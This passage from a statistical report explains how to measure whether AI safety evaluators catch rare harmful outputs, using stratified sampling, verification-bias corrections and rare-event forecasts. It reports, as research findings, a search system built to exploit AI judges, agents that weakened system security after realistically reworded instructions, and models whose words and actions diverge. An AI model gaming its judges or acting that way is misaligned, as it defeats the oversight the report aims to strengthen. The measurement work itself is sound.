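The extremist forecast is by far the worst overall but the best on extreme outcomes. Those outcomes average about 2.1, mostly because the noise was large and positive. The noise was unpredictable, so the perfect forecast averages only about 0.7 for them. The extremist forecast adds 2.5 every time, which overshoots these outcomes by slightly less than the perfect forecast falls short.

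Lerch and colleagues found a similar effect in real forecasts of American growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that did best across all quarters scored worse than a simpler one when they counted only the quarters with the lowest growth. When they counted only the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense. The problem is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. In the simulation, the ranking was correct again once the noise was small enough.

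Testing an AI evaluator only on outputs that people rated severe creates the same incentive. Raising all its scores by a constant would reduce its under-scoring, and flagging everything would give it a tail recall of 100%. In the example of 1,000 outputs, flagging everything would mean 1,000 reviews to find 20 tail items. Tail recall should therefore always appear with the flag rate or the false-positive rate. Fixing the flag rate prevents an evaluator from raising its tail recall just by flagging more outputs, because each new flag has to replace another.

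Lerch and colleagues say that grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids the dilemma. Precision does this because it is calculated only from the outputs the evaluator flagged, but it can't show which harmful outputs the evaluator missed.

They propose scoring all the cases, if necessary with a formula that gives more weight to errors about extreme values. One such formula applies to forecasts that give a probability for each possible level. At every level above a threshold, it squares the difference between the forecast probability of staying at or below that level and what happened (1 if the outcome stayed at or below it, 0 if not), then adds up the results. In the simulation, this formula ranked the perfect forecast first again. But if extreme cases are so scarce that the sample contains none, the forecast that gives them the lowest probability gets the best score. Similarly,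 an evaluator that never flags anything makes no mistakes on a test set without tail items.

### Indices for very rare events

Some measures used in forecasting also become uninformative as events get rarer. Ferro and Stephenson compared 6,266 measurements of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland with the matching forecasts from Britain's Met Office. As they raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, the hit rate (the forecasters' term for recall) and the false-positive rate both fell towards zero. The odds ratio, another common measure, grew towards infinity. Both trends make it hard to compare skill at different levels of rarity.

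Their extremal dependence index measures how quickly performance declines:

EDI = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H),

where H is the hit rate and F the false-positive rate. It runs from −1 to 1, and random forecasts score 0. For an evaluator that follows the normal model with a correlation of 0.5 and flags as many items as the tail contains, the index stays at about 0.4 from the worst 10% of outputs to the worst 0.1%, even though recall falls sharply.

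That stability makes the index useful for comparing evaluators tested on tails of different sizes, but it is a poor main measure of safety because a steady 0.4 doesn't show that the evaluator misses 95% of the outputs in the smallest tail.

An evaluator can also score well on the index by flagging too many outputs. Whenever recall is 100%, ln H is zero and the index equals 1, even if the evaluator also flags 99% of harmless outputs. Ferro and Stephenson recommend calculating the index only after adjusting the threshold so that the number of flags equals the number of events, which removes this problem. To compare A and B this way, a team would first have to adjust their thresholds so that each flags 20 outputs instead of 50.

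### The average of the worst outputs

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is a measure from finance that is easy to confuse with recall. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, define it in two steps. Value-at-risk at level β is the lowest amount that losses stay at or below with probability β. CVaR is the average of the losses at or above that amount:

CVaR = 1/(1 − β) × ∫ L p(L) dL, for L from the value-at-risk upwards,

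where p is the probability density of losses L. With β = 0.98 and severity scores in place of losses, CVaR is the average severity of the worst 2% of outputs. It helps a developer decide whether a new version of a model has less harmful worst cases. Value-at-risk gives only the point where the worst 2% begins, so it wouldn't change if the most severe outputs became ten times worse.

Making the model safer should lower the model's CVaR, but the evaluator's recall could stay the same or get worse.

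Calculating CVaR from an evaluator's scores mixes the two. Suppose people would rate the 20 tail items 10 and all other outputs 1, so the true CVaR, the average of the worst 2%, is 10. An evaluator that gives 6 of the tail items a 10 and everything else a 1 produces a CVaR of 3.7. If it also gives 14 harmless outputs a 10, the CVaR rises to the correct value of 10, although the evaluator still misses 14 of the 20 tail items. Estimates of how often harm occurs have a similar weakness, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) lists its AI judge as a potential source of error.

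*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses human ratings to limit this problem. Its system generates several responses to each prompt and discards those whose machine harm score is above a cutoff. Raters score all the candidate responses for a sample of prompts, and the method picks the highest cutoff at which CVaR stays below a chosen limit, with a margin for sampling error. It calculates CVaR from the human ratings, using the worst remaining response to each prompt, so the guarantee doesn't require the machine scores to be accurate.

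The method was tested on the toxicity of responses to 10,000 prompts, using three machine scorers whose Spearman correlations with the reference were 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78. CVaR stayed within the limit for all three. The main effect of a weaker scorer was that the system had to generate more responses before one passed.

The evidence is limited, though. The "human" ratings came from an existing toxicity classifier. The tests covered the worst half, quarter and tenth of prompts, but most safety teams use "the tail" to mean a much smaller group. The guarantee also holds only for prompts like those in the sample.

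### Order at the top of a ranking

Developers also use evaluators to rank whole models, and here the question is whether the order is right among the leaders. The usual measure is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It treats a swap at the bottom like a swap at the top. A top-weighted version, τ_AP, penalises errors near the top more:

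τ_AP = 2/(n − 1) × Σ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1, summed over positions i from 2 to n.

C(i) is the number of items that both people and the evaluator rank above the evaluator's i-th item. With five items, τ is 0.8 whether the evaluator swaps the top two or the bottom two, but τ_AP is 0.5 for the top swap and 0.875 for the bottom swap.

A top-weighted correlation is poor at detecting missed harm. Suppose an evaluator ranks 1,000 outputs perfectly, except that it puts the most harmful one last. The top-weighted correlation τ_AP is still 0.998, slightly higher than the ordinary τ of 0.996, because only the last output in the evaluator's list has others wrongly ranked above it. The measure is better for comparing models than for finding individual outputs.

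The best evidence on rankings comes from research on search engines, where language models now often replace the people who judge whether a document answers a query. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, examined 75 systems from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. An AI judge and human assessors ranked the systems very similarly overall, but agreed less on the order of the top systems.

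| Systems compared, chosen by human ranking | Kendall's τ | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | about 6% |
| Top 60 | 0.84–0.85 | 8% |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 24% |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 21% |

Human assessors ranked the AI judge's top system fifth. They ranked its fifth-place system 28th, but that system's developers had built it to exploit AI judging.

Some of this drop comes from range restriction, since the leading systems are more alike than the full set. Under the normal model, an overall τ of 0.89 would fall to about 0.75 among the top 20, so range restriction alone probably doesn't explain the observed 0.51. Chance may explain some of the rest, because people judged only 27 queries, but there are no error bars. The reverse effect matters when a developer reports a high τ, because adding more systems of varied quality can raise the correlation even if the judge can't separate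 the best ones (*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, 2025).

*Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) found the same pattern on another collection, where τ_AP and rank-biased overlap, another top-weighted measure, were significantly lower than Kendall's τ. However, the human and AI labels covered different queries, which may explain some of the disagreement.

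A ranking of systems can also be roughly right when the judgements of individual documents are very poor. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) kept 256 human labels per query and filled in the rest automatically. AI judges agreed only moderately with people on individual documents (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32 to 0.58) because they accepted many more documents as relevant. They did this for all systems alike, so the order of the systems changed little. Even labelling every remaining document irrelevant, which can't identify any additional relevant documents, gave a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with the human ranking of systems by recall over the first 50 results. For safety, the equivalent would be an evaluator that ranks models fairly well but never flags a harmful output beyond those that people have already labelled.

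The most reliable measure also varies between studies. In that experiment, rankings based on the position of the first relevant result were the least stable. *NormasTCU* (2026), which tested searches of Brazilian Portuguese documents, found AI labels adequate for comparing systems by a measure of that kind, but not by precision or recall over the first ten results. A developer therefore can't assume that an evaluator validated on one measure will work for another.

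Drug discovery is a closer parallel to finding individual outputs. Docking programs score how well a molecule should fit a target protein, and researchers train faster models to predict those scores. *A Database for Large-Scale Docking and Experimental Results* reports that the models' predictions could correlate highly with the docking scores and still fail to pick out the top-scoring 0.01% of molecules.

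## Drawing a sample with enough rare cases

All of these measures depend on labelled tail items, but a simple random sample contains very few. If one output in 1,000 belongs to the tail, a random sample of 2,000 outputs will contain two tail items on average, and about one time in seven it will contain none. With two tail items, measured recall can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

A larger random sample soon costs too much. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated that estimating a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence, takes 95,941 labels. Estimating recall takes even more. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 guide for lawyers, write that estimating it to within five percentage points requires a sample containing about 385 relevant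 documents. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, finding that many harmful outputs means labelling about 385,000, which would cost roughly $2.5 million at the rates in RAND's grading pilot.

### Sampling by score

Even an imperfect evaluator usually gives tail items higher scores than most other outputs. A tester can therefore label a larger share of the high-scoring outputs and correct for the unequal shares afterwards. This is a form of stratified sampling, and it has six steps:

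1. Fix the population, such as every output that one version of a model produced in one week. Fix the evaluator's threshold too.
2. Score every output and divide the population into groups, called strata, by score. The threshold should be one of the boundaries.
3. Draw a random sample from each stratum, taking a much larger share of the high-scoring outputs.
4. Always sample the unflagged outputs, including those with the lowest scores, because every miss is among them.
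5. Shuffle the samples together and have people label them without seeing the scores.
6. Give each labelled output a sampling weight equal to one over its chance of selection. If people label 200 of the 500 outputs in a stratum, each has a weight of 2.5.

For each labelled output i, let w be its weight, let y be 1 if it belongs to the tail and 0 if not, and let f be 1 if the evaluator flagged it and 0 if not. Then

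estimated tail recall = Σ wᵢyᵢfᵢ / Σ wᵢyᵢ.

The lower sum estimates the number of tail items in the population. Dividing it by the population size gives the prevalence, so both figures come from the same labels. Wei and colleagues explain that a poor scoring model makes a stratified estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people assign every label.

The weights must be applied to the counts before they are divided to get recall. Averaging the recall of each stratum doesn't work, because recall is 100% in any flagged stratum and 0% in any unflagged one.

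Hiding the evaluator's scores from annotators matters because a person who knows that an output passed may read it less carefully. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safety in audio models, annotators labelled 500 responses without knowing the judge's verdict, which model had produced each response or whether a defence was switched on. By contrast, the reviewers in *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), which looks for add-ons to AI agents that are dangerous in combination, saw two language models' verdicts and reasons beside each item. The reviewers' labels may agree with the models more than independent labels would.

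### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator flags 500 of 100,000 outputs. People label 200 of the 500 and find 120 tail items. Each label has a weight of 2.5, so the flagged outputs contain about 300 tail items. People also label 2,000 of the 99,500 unflagged outputs and find 2 tail items. These labels have a weight of 49.75, so the evaluator missed about 100. The estimate is

recall = (120 × 2.5) / (120 × 2.5 + 2 × 49.75) = 300 / 399.5 = 75%.

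The estimated prevalence is 0.4%. Without the weights, recall would appear to be 120/122, or 98%.

The 75% depends heavily on the two tail items among the unflagged outputs, so it needs a confidence interval. The textbook method, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives a range of −38 to 237 misses. A negative number of misses is impossible, and the upper limit is too low because the method assumes a symmetrical bell curve, which fits badly when the count is this small.

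An exact interval, also called a Clopper-Pearson interval, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the miss rate at which a sample of 2,000 would have a 2.5% chance of containing two or fewer tail items. Its lower limit is the rate at which the sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing two or more. Here the limits are 0.012% and 0.361% of the unflagged outputs, or about 12 and 359 misses, so recall could be from about 46% to 96%.

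This range doesn't include sampling error in the estimate of 300 detected tail items. The true number could be from about 270 to 330, but this alone would only move recall between 73% and 77%. Labeling more unflagged outputs is therefore more useful than labeling the remaining 300 flagged ones.

The next table shows how the result would change if the 2,000 unflagged outputs had contained a different number of tail items.

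| Tail items found | Estimated misses | Estimated recall | 95% interval for misses | Range for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0–183 | 62–100% |
| 1 | 50 | 86% | 1–277 | 52–100% |
| 2 | 100 | 75% | 12–359 | 46–96% |
| 3 | 149 | 67% | 31–436 | 41–91% |

If the evaluator had really missed 100 tail items, each of these four results would have had a 13% to 27% chance of occurring. Two teams could follow the same procedure on the same outputs, and one could report a recall of 100% while the other reported 67%.

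Misses can remain even when a random sample of the unflagged outputs contains no tail items. If a share p of the unflagged outputs belongs to the tail, the chance that n random ones include no tail items is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n (the rule of three). If none of 2,000 labeled outputs is in the tail, the tester can be 95% confident that p is at most 0.15%, which still allows about 149 misses and a recall as low as 67%. The table gives a higher limit of 183 misses because it uses a two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end.

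To claim a recall of at least 90% with 300 tail items detected, a tester must rule out more than 33 misses. By the same rule, this requires labeling about 9,000 unflagged outputs and finding no tail items among them. Even an evaluator with a true recall of 95% would pass this test less than a quarter of the time.

### When a few labels carry most of the weight

*Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that use software tools, shows how much weights can matter. One of its categories covers responses in which the model's words and actions don't match. A human rater labelled 83 responses, drawn separately from each of the judge's four categories, and the researchers weighted the labels to represent 16,822 responses.

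The rater put 16 responses in the mismatch category. The judge had put 14 of them there too and had classified the other two as plain compliance. Without weights, the judge's recall would be 14/16, or 88%. But the judge had classified about 86% of all responses as plain compliance, so each of those two labels represents far more responses than each of the other 14. With weights, an estimated 12.9% of all responses belong in the mismatch category. The 14 labels account for only 5.7 percentage points of that, so recall falls to 44%. The other two labels supply more than half of the estimate, which explains why its 95% interval is so wide, from 4.9% to 24.1%.

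Unweighted agreement figures have a similar problem. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 between its judge and a human who labelled 185 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The researchers deliberately included extra unsafe responses, which makes the check more informative about them, but the kappa could differ on the full set.

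### Verification bias

Medical researchers have long known that checking mostly flagged cases makes a test look better at finding disease than it is. A biopsy is unpleasant and sometimes risky, so doctors mainly perform it on patients whose screening result was abnormal. The resulting error is called verification bias. Begg and Greenes developed the standard correction, which Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate with an invented cancer screening programme:

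| Screening result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found | Estimated cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had biopsies, screening detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 91%. But doctors biopsied three-quarters of the patients with abnormal results and only a tenth of those with normal results. The weighted estimator above, with these two groups as strata, scales each group up to its full size and gives an estimate of 67 of 117 cancers detected, or 57%.

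Cronin and Vickers mainly argue that the correction becomes unreliable when few missed cases turn up. If the 40 biopsies found one missed cancer instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 87%, and if they found none, it would be 100%. They found the same weakness in a published study of a test for human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical cancer. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but only 122 of the 435 women had received the definitive examination, and none of those was a missed case. One missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%.

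Bootstrapping, a common way to estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, doesn't solve this because it can't create missed cases that the original sample didn't include. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening programmes with 5,000 patients, of whom 10% received the definitive test. The bootstrap intervals for a measure of overall accuracy should have contained the true value 95% of the time but did so only 77% of the time.

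The correction also assumes that only the test result affects who gets checked. If doctors biopsy patients with normal scans because they have symptoms, those patients are more likely to have cancer than others with normal scans, and the correction will overestimate the number of missed cases. The same would happen if an AI developer labelled the unflagged outputs that users had complained about and treated them as a random sample of all unflagged outputs. Complaints are a good way to find misses, but the outputs users complain about need their own stratum.

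When nobody checks any negative cases, no correction is possible. *When Safe Skills Collide* drew all 200 of its human-checked items from 47,075 candidates that its detector had flagged. Like the one in Schwinn and colleagues' study, this sample can measure precision but not recall. Precision remains reliable in such studies because, as *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains, a test's predictive values are unbiased when its result alone determines which cases get checked.

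Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had this bias without their authors recognising it.

### How lawyers sample discarded documents

In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents, and companies often use keyword searches or AI to pick them out of millions. Lawyers call the documents left behind the null set, and the share of them that are relevant the elusion rate. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), a drug-pricing case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois decided that the drug company should check a random sample of its null set. The company had objected to the cost but offered no evidence of it.

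The plaintiffs in that case had asked for a sample with 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes this phrase as an obscure way to ask for a random sample of about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes the profession's "odd fixation" on 2,399. The margin applies to the elusion rate, so it is much looser than it sounds. In the example above, 2% of the unflagged outputs is 1,990, over six times the number of tail items detected.

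Recall can also be poor when the elusion rate is low. Ahmadia and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that sells document-review software, give an example in which 100,000 of a million documents are relevant. The software selects 100,000 documents, of which 55,000 are relevant. The 900,000 it discards include the other 45,000, so the elusion rate is only 5%, but recall is 55%. Their guide recommends a simple random sample for checking most finished reviews. That works when a tenth of the documents are relevant, but would be very inefficient for harms that occur once in 1,000 outputs.

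*Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* (Favro, 2023), an order in a patent dispute, describes a case much like the worked example. Deal Genius had produced 54 documents from a set of searches, then checked 2,397 documents from the null set and found 2 relevant ones. The null set had grown to 662,502 documents, so it contained an estimated 550 or so relevant ones (Favro rounded the rate and got 530), with an exact 95% interval from about 67 to 2,000. If those 54 documents were all the relevant ones the searches had found, recall was about 9%, even though the elusion rate was only 0.08%.

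A new search term then found 28 more documents, all relevant. None of them had been in the sample, which covered about one document in 276 and so had about a 90% chance of containing none of the 28. Favro, a special master appointed by the court, thought their absence was suspicious. Favro was still right to order a further search, because the sample could be used to estimate the number of missing documents but was far too small to find most of them.

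### Where to spend the labels

Testers can improve the estimate by dividing the unflagged outputs into several strata. For a fixed number of labels, the most precise design allocates them according to

labels in stratum h ∝ N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)),

where N_h is the number of outputs in the stratum and p_h is the share that belongs to the tail. A stratum gets more labels if it is large or if its tail items are less rare.

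In the worked example, suppose 4,500 of the unflagged outputs scored just below the threshold and contain 80 of the 100 misses, while the other 95,000 contain 20. The formula assigns about 600 of the 2,000 labels to the near-threshold outputs and 1,400 to the rest. This reduces the standard error of the estimated number of misses from 70 to 44. Labeling outputs chosen at random from the whole unflagged set would take about 5,100 labels to reach the same standard error.

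This improves the estimate on average, but it can't rule out misses among the low-scoring outputs. The 1,400 labels there will usually include no tail items, and by the rule of three, there could still be about 204 misses in that stratum. Taking too few labels from it would be worse, because if people labelled only 100 of the 95,000 outputs, a single tail item would add 950 misses to the estimate.

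The tester doesn't know p_h in advance, so Wei and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample in each stratum to decide how to allocate the remaining labels. They add one imaginary tail item and one imaginary harmless item to each pilot, so that a stratum where the pilot found no tail items still gets labels. In simulations with 1.7 million online comments, they tested a keyword filter that classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but removed only a third of the toxic ones. The best design needed up to half as many labels as random sampling. Using more strata did not help when toxic comments were rarer, because each pilot sample became too small.

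The researchers also used the method to estimate what share of personal attacks moderators removed from six forums on Reddit. The estimates ranged from 10% on r/politics to 84% on r/legaladvice. These are upper limits, because the researchers had to assume that every removed comment was an attack. The published intervals are also too narrow. The researchers calculate that estimating the prevalence of attacks on r/politics to within 20% would take 1,033 labels, but they report a margin of only 8% from 400 labels. A margin of about 32% is more plausible, which would put the share of attacks removed on r/politics between about 8% and 14%.

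Gray, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons*, measured the benefit of stratifying in a simulation at the Reserve Bank of Australia. The bank uses a language model to find paragraphs about wages in its notes from interviews with businesses. The researchers simulated 400,000 paragraphs in ten score bands and compared labeling 600 at random with labeling 60 from each band, repeating each design 1,000 times. Under both designs, the estimates averaged the true recall of 95%, but stratifying cut their spread from 0.034 to 0.014. The researchers call these figures variances, but their size fits standard deviations. If they are standard deviations, random sampling would need about six times as many labels to match the precision of stratifying.

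A safety team should expect a smaller gain. The model classified about 7% of paragraphs as about wages, so even the random samples contained about 40 of them. The simulation also assumed that paragraphs with low scores were very rarely about wages. If an evaluator gives some severe harms its lowest scores, that assumption fails, and those missed harms would be as hard to find as in a random sample.

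### Stratified importance sampling

Stratified sampling gives every output in a stratum the same chance of selection. Importance sampling gives each output its own chance, based on a guess about how likely it is to be an error, and then weights the sampled outputs to correct for the unequal chances. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines the two methods. It divides the population into strata, allocates labels to each stratum in proportion to its size, and samples likely errors more often within each one.

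The Amazon researchers tested this on six datasets. On images of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong about 1% of the time, 100 labels gave as precise an estimate of the error rate as about 900 from random sampling. On a set of breast cancer records, importance sampling alone was slightly worse than random sampling because the guesses it relied on were poor, but the combined method was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling. On another set of digits, though, the combined method was only 2.2 times as efficient as random sampling, while importance sampling alone was 3.4 times as efficient.

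These experiments measured overall error rates, which include false alarms. To estimate only misses, a tester would apply the method to just the unflagged outputs and count tail items as errors. The main danger is a tail item that the evaluator confidently fails to flag. The method is very unlikely to select such an item, so the estimate will usually be too low. On the rare occasions when the item is selected, its huge weight will make the estimate far too high. Setting a minimum chance of selection for every output limits this problem.

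For very rare categories, *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) proposes an adaptive version that updates the chances of selection as labels arrive. This could correct poor initial guesses, but it needs several rounds of labelling, and Marsigli and Lopez de Haro chose a fixed design partly to avoid that.

### A second evaluator

A second evaluator can identify outputs that the first one wrongly passed if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it flags 1,000 of the 99,500 unflagged outputs in the worked example, including 60 of the 100 misses. A tester could treat these 1,000 as a separate stratum and label 300 of them, along with 1,700 of the remaining 98,500. This would find about 18 misses in the new stratum, compared with 2 in the original sample, and cut the standard error from 70 to about 50. The larger group still needs labels because it contains the 40 outputs that both evaluators missed.

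The overlap between two evaluators also gives a rough estimate of recall. Suppose people check everything that either evaluator flags and confirm 300 tail items from the first and 200 from the second, with 150 in both groups. If the second evaluator's 200 were a random sample of all tail items, the first evaluator's recall would be 150/200, or 75%. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a more elaborate method from the same family to document review. The method estimates how many relevant documents reviewers haven't found, so they can stop once they reach a target recall. It worked well in simulations.

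This estimate will probably be too high for AI evaluators because it assumes that the two evaluators' misses are independent. Lee and colleagues found far more shared misses than independence would predict. The calculation also leaves out harms that neither evaluator recognises. It is therefore better to use a second evaluator to choose which outputs people label than to replace the labels.

### Planted and elicited cases

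Testers can also plant outputs they already know to be harmful, as Apollo Research did with coding sessions, and count how many the evaluator flags. This can give them as many rare cases as they are willing to write. If an evaluator flags 180 of 200 planted cases, the exact 95% confidence interval for its recall on such cases is 85% to 94%, far narrower than the interval in the worked example.

Planted cases may be easier to recognise than natural ones, as the deliberately bad responses were for Landesberg's judge. They can also have unnatural wording or describe an implausible situation, which could make them easier or harder to catch. They have no sampling weight because they don't come from the population, so the tester must leave them out of the estimates of prevalence and recall. They are still useful as a minimum standard, since an evaluator that misses blatant planted cases is not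 ready for use. The tester can also plant a few among the 2,000 unflagged outputs to check whether the human labellers are still paying attention after hours of harmless text.

More natural cases can come from the model's own behaviour. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly reworded ordinary instructions to AI agents that operate a computer, keeping the instructions realistic and harmless, until the agent did something unsafe. For example, an agent asked to set up one restricted account weakened the security settings of the whole system. On operating-system tasks, up to 72.5% of their starting points eventually led Claude 4.5 Haiku to behave harmfully.

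But an automated evaluator determined when each search had succeeded. If the evaluator missed an agent's harmful action, the search continued, so the collection of successful cases leaves out those misses. Testing the same evaluator on that collection would greatly overstate its recall.

Jones and colleagues did search for misses separately. Three researchers examined 50 randomly chosen runs that the evaluator had judged harmless, and their majority vote confirmed all but one of the verdicts (98%). In a separate check of runs that the evaluator had flagged, people confirmed 79.5%. They call these figures the true negative rate and the true positive rate, but the second is precision, and recall can't be calculated from either figure without knowing how many runs the evaluator flagged and how many it passed. If it had flagged 100 runs and passed another 100, these figures would imply about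 2 misses and a recall of 98%. If it had flagged 100 and passed 10,000, they would imply about 200 misses and a recall of 28%.

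## Estimating harms too rare to appear in the sample

The sampling methods above only work if a developer's existing outputs include some harmful ones. Before release there may be none. If people check 10,000 test outputs and find no serious harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000, so a service with 100 million conversations a day could still produce 30,000 harmful ones. Testing more outputs soon becomes impractical. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

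Researchers have tried to estimate the rates of these rare harms from far fewer outputs than direct sampling would need. They have done this by extrapolating from the riskiest queries, by sampling from a more harmful variant of the model, and by working towards severe outputs in steps. These methods estimate how often harmful outputs occur, not what share of the most harmful ones an evaluator catches (tail recall). But an automated evaluator is usually used to classify outputs as harmful, so its errors affect the estimate.

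### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts how risk grows as a model receives more queries. Most tests draw one output per query and record whether it was harmful. Jones and colleagues instead measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly drawn output shows the harmful behaviour. If a model refuses a request 9,999 times in 10,000 and complies once, the request's elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, but a test that draws one output will almost certainly record the request as safe.

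The forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find S, the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit the straight line log S = aψ + b.
4. For a deployment with n queries, set S = 1/n. This gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability through p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

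This method forecasts the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Suppose 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and 0.1% have one of at least 10⁻⁴. Between these two points, −log p shrinks by a factor of 1.5. If the line stays straight, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so the forecast is 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000.

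The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under broad conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families of distributions. In the Gumbel family, the share of values above a high level falls exponentially as the level rises, so its logarithm follows a straight line. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores behave this way. Their only theoretical argument is an analogy with the scaling laws of model training, so the main evidence for the assumption is how well the forecasts work.

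To test them, the researchers generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They made forecasts from small subsets of the queries and compared these with the results in much larger subsets. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. These large errors probably involved very small probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 0.02.

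The researchers compared their straight-line method with a log-normal fit, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so depends mostly on ordinary queries. The log-normal fit underestimated the highest risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give a developer false reassurance. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so the straight line tends to err on the side of caution.

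The same line can forecast both the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold and the chance that a deployment produces at least one harmful output. That chance can be high even if no single query looks dangerous. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful output is 63%.

| Forecast | Average error, straight line | Average error, log-normal fit |
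|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are measured in orders of magnitude. The straight-line fit also did better on multiple-choice questions about power-seeking and self-preservation, although a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

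Only ten queries determine the line, so a different test set can change the forecast a great deal. The largest deployments in the experiments were about a thousand times the size of the test set, while a real service may receive billions of queries. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, but attackers change their queries in response to the model. Pernice and Aranguri, who developed a different method for estimating rare failures, add that the pattern may reflect the mix of prompts in a dataset more than the randomness of the model's outputs. If so, a developer would need a new forecast whenever the mix changed.

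Most of these experiments also used a narrow definition of harm. To save computation, the researchers calculated the probability of one exact sentence for each topic, so the same information in other words didn't count. In a smaller experiment, they drew at least 100 outputs per query and counted those that contained a key word. This method catches more wordings, but it could also count a refusal that mentions the word. In some of these tests, at least one deployment query had an elicitation probability above 50%, but no query in the test set did. The forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

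### Sampling from a more harmful variant

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues use an AI judge instead of a fixed sentence. They first gave five models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, and drew 10,000 outputs for each request. The table shows the share of requests for which the judge flagged at least one output. The middle column uses a single output per request, with the model always picking the most likely next word.

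| Model | One output | 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Drawing 10,000 outputs for every request is expensive. Importance sampling, the method described earlier for choosing which outputs to label, can reduce this cost too. The researchers generate outputs from a variant of the model that produces harm more often, then weight each one by how much less often the original model would have produced it:

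estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ [P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ),

where k is the number of outputs, P(xᵢ) and Q(xᵢ) are the probabilities of output xᵢ under the original model and the variant, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge flags the output and 0 if not. Suppose the judge flags 300 of 1,000 outputs from the variant, and the variant was 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce each of them. Each flagged output then counts as a thousandth, and the estimate is 0.3/1,000, or 3 in 10,000. A thousand outputs from the original model would probably have contained no harmful ones at all.

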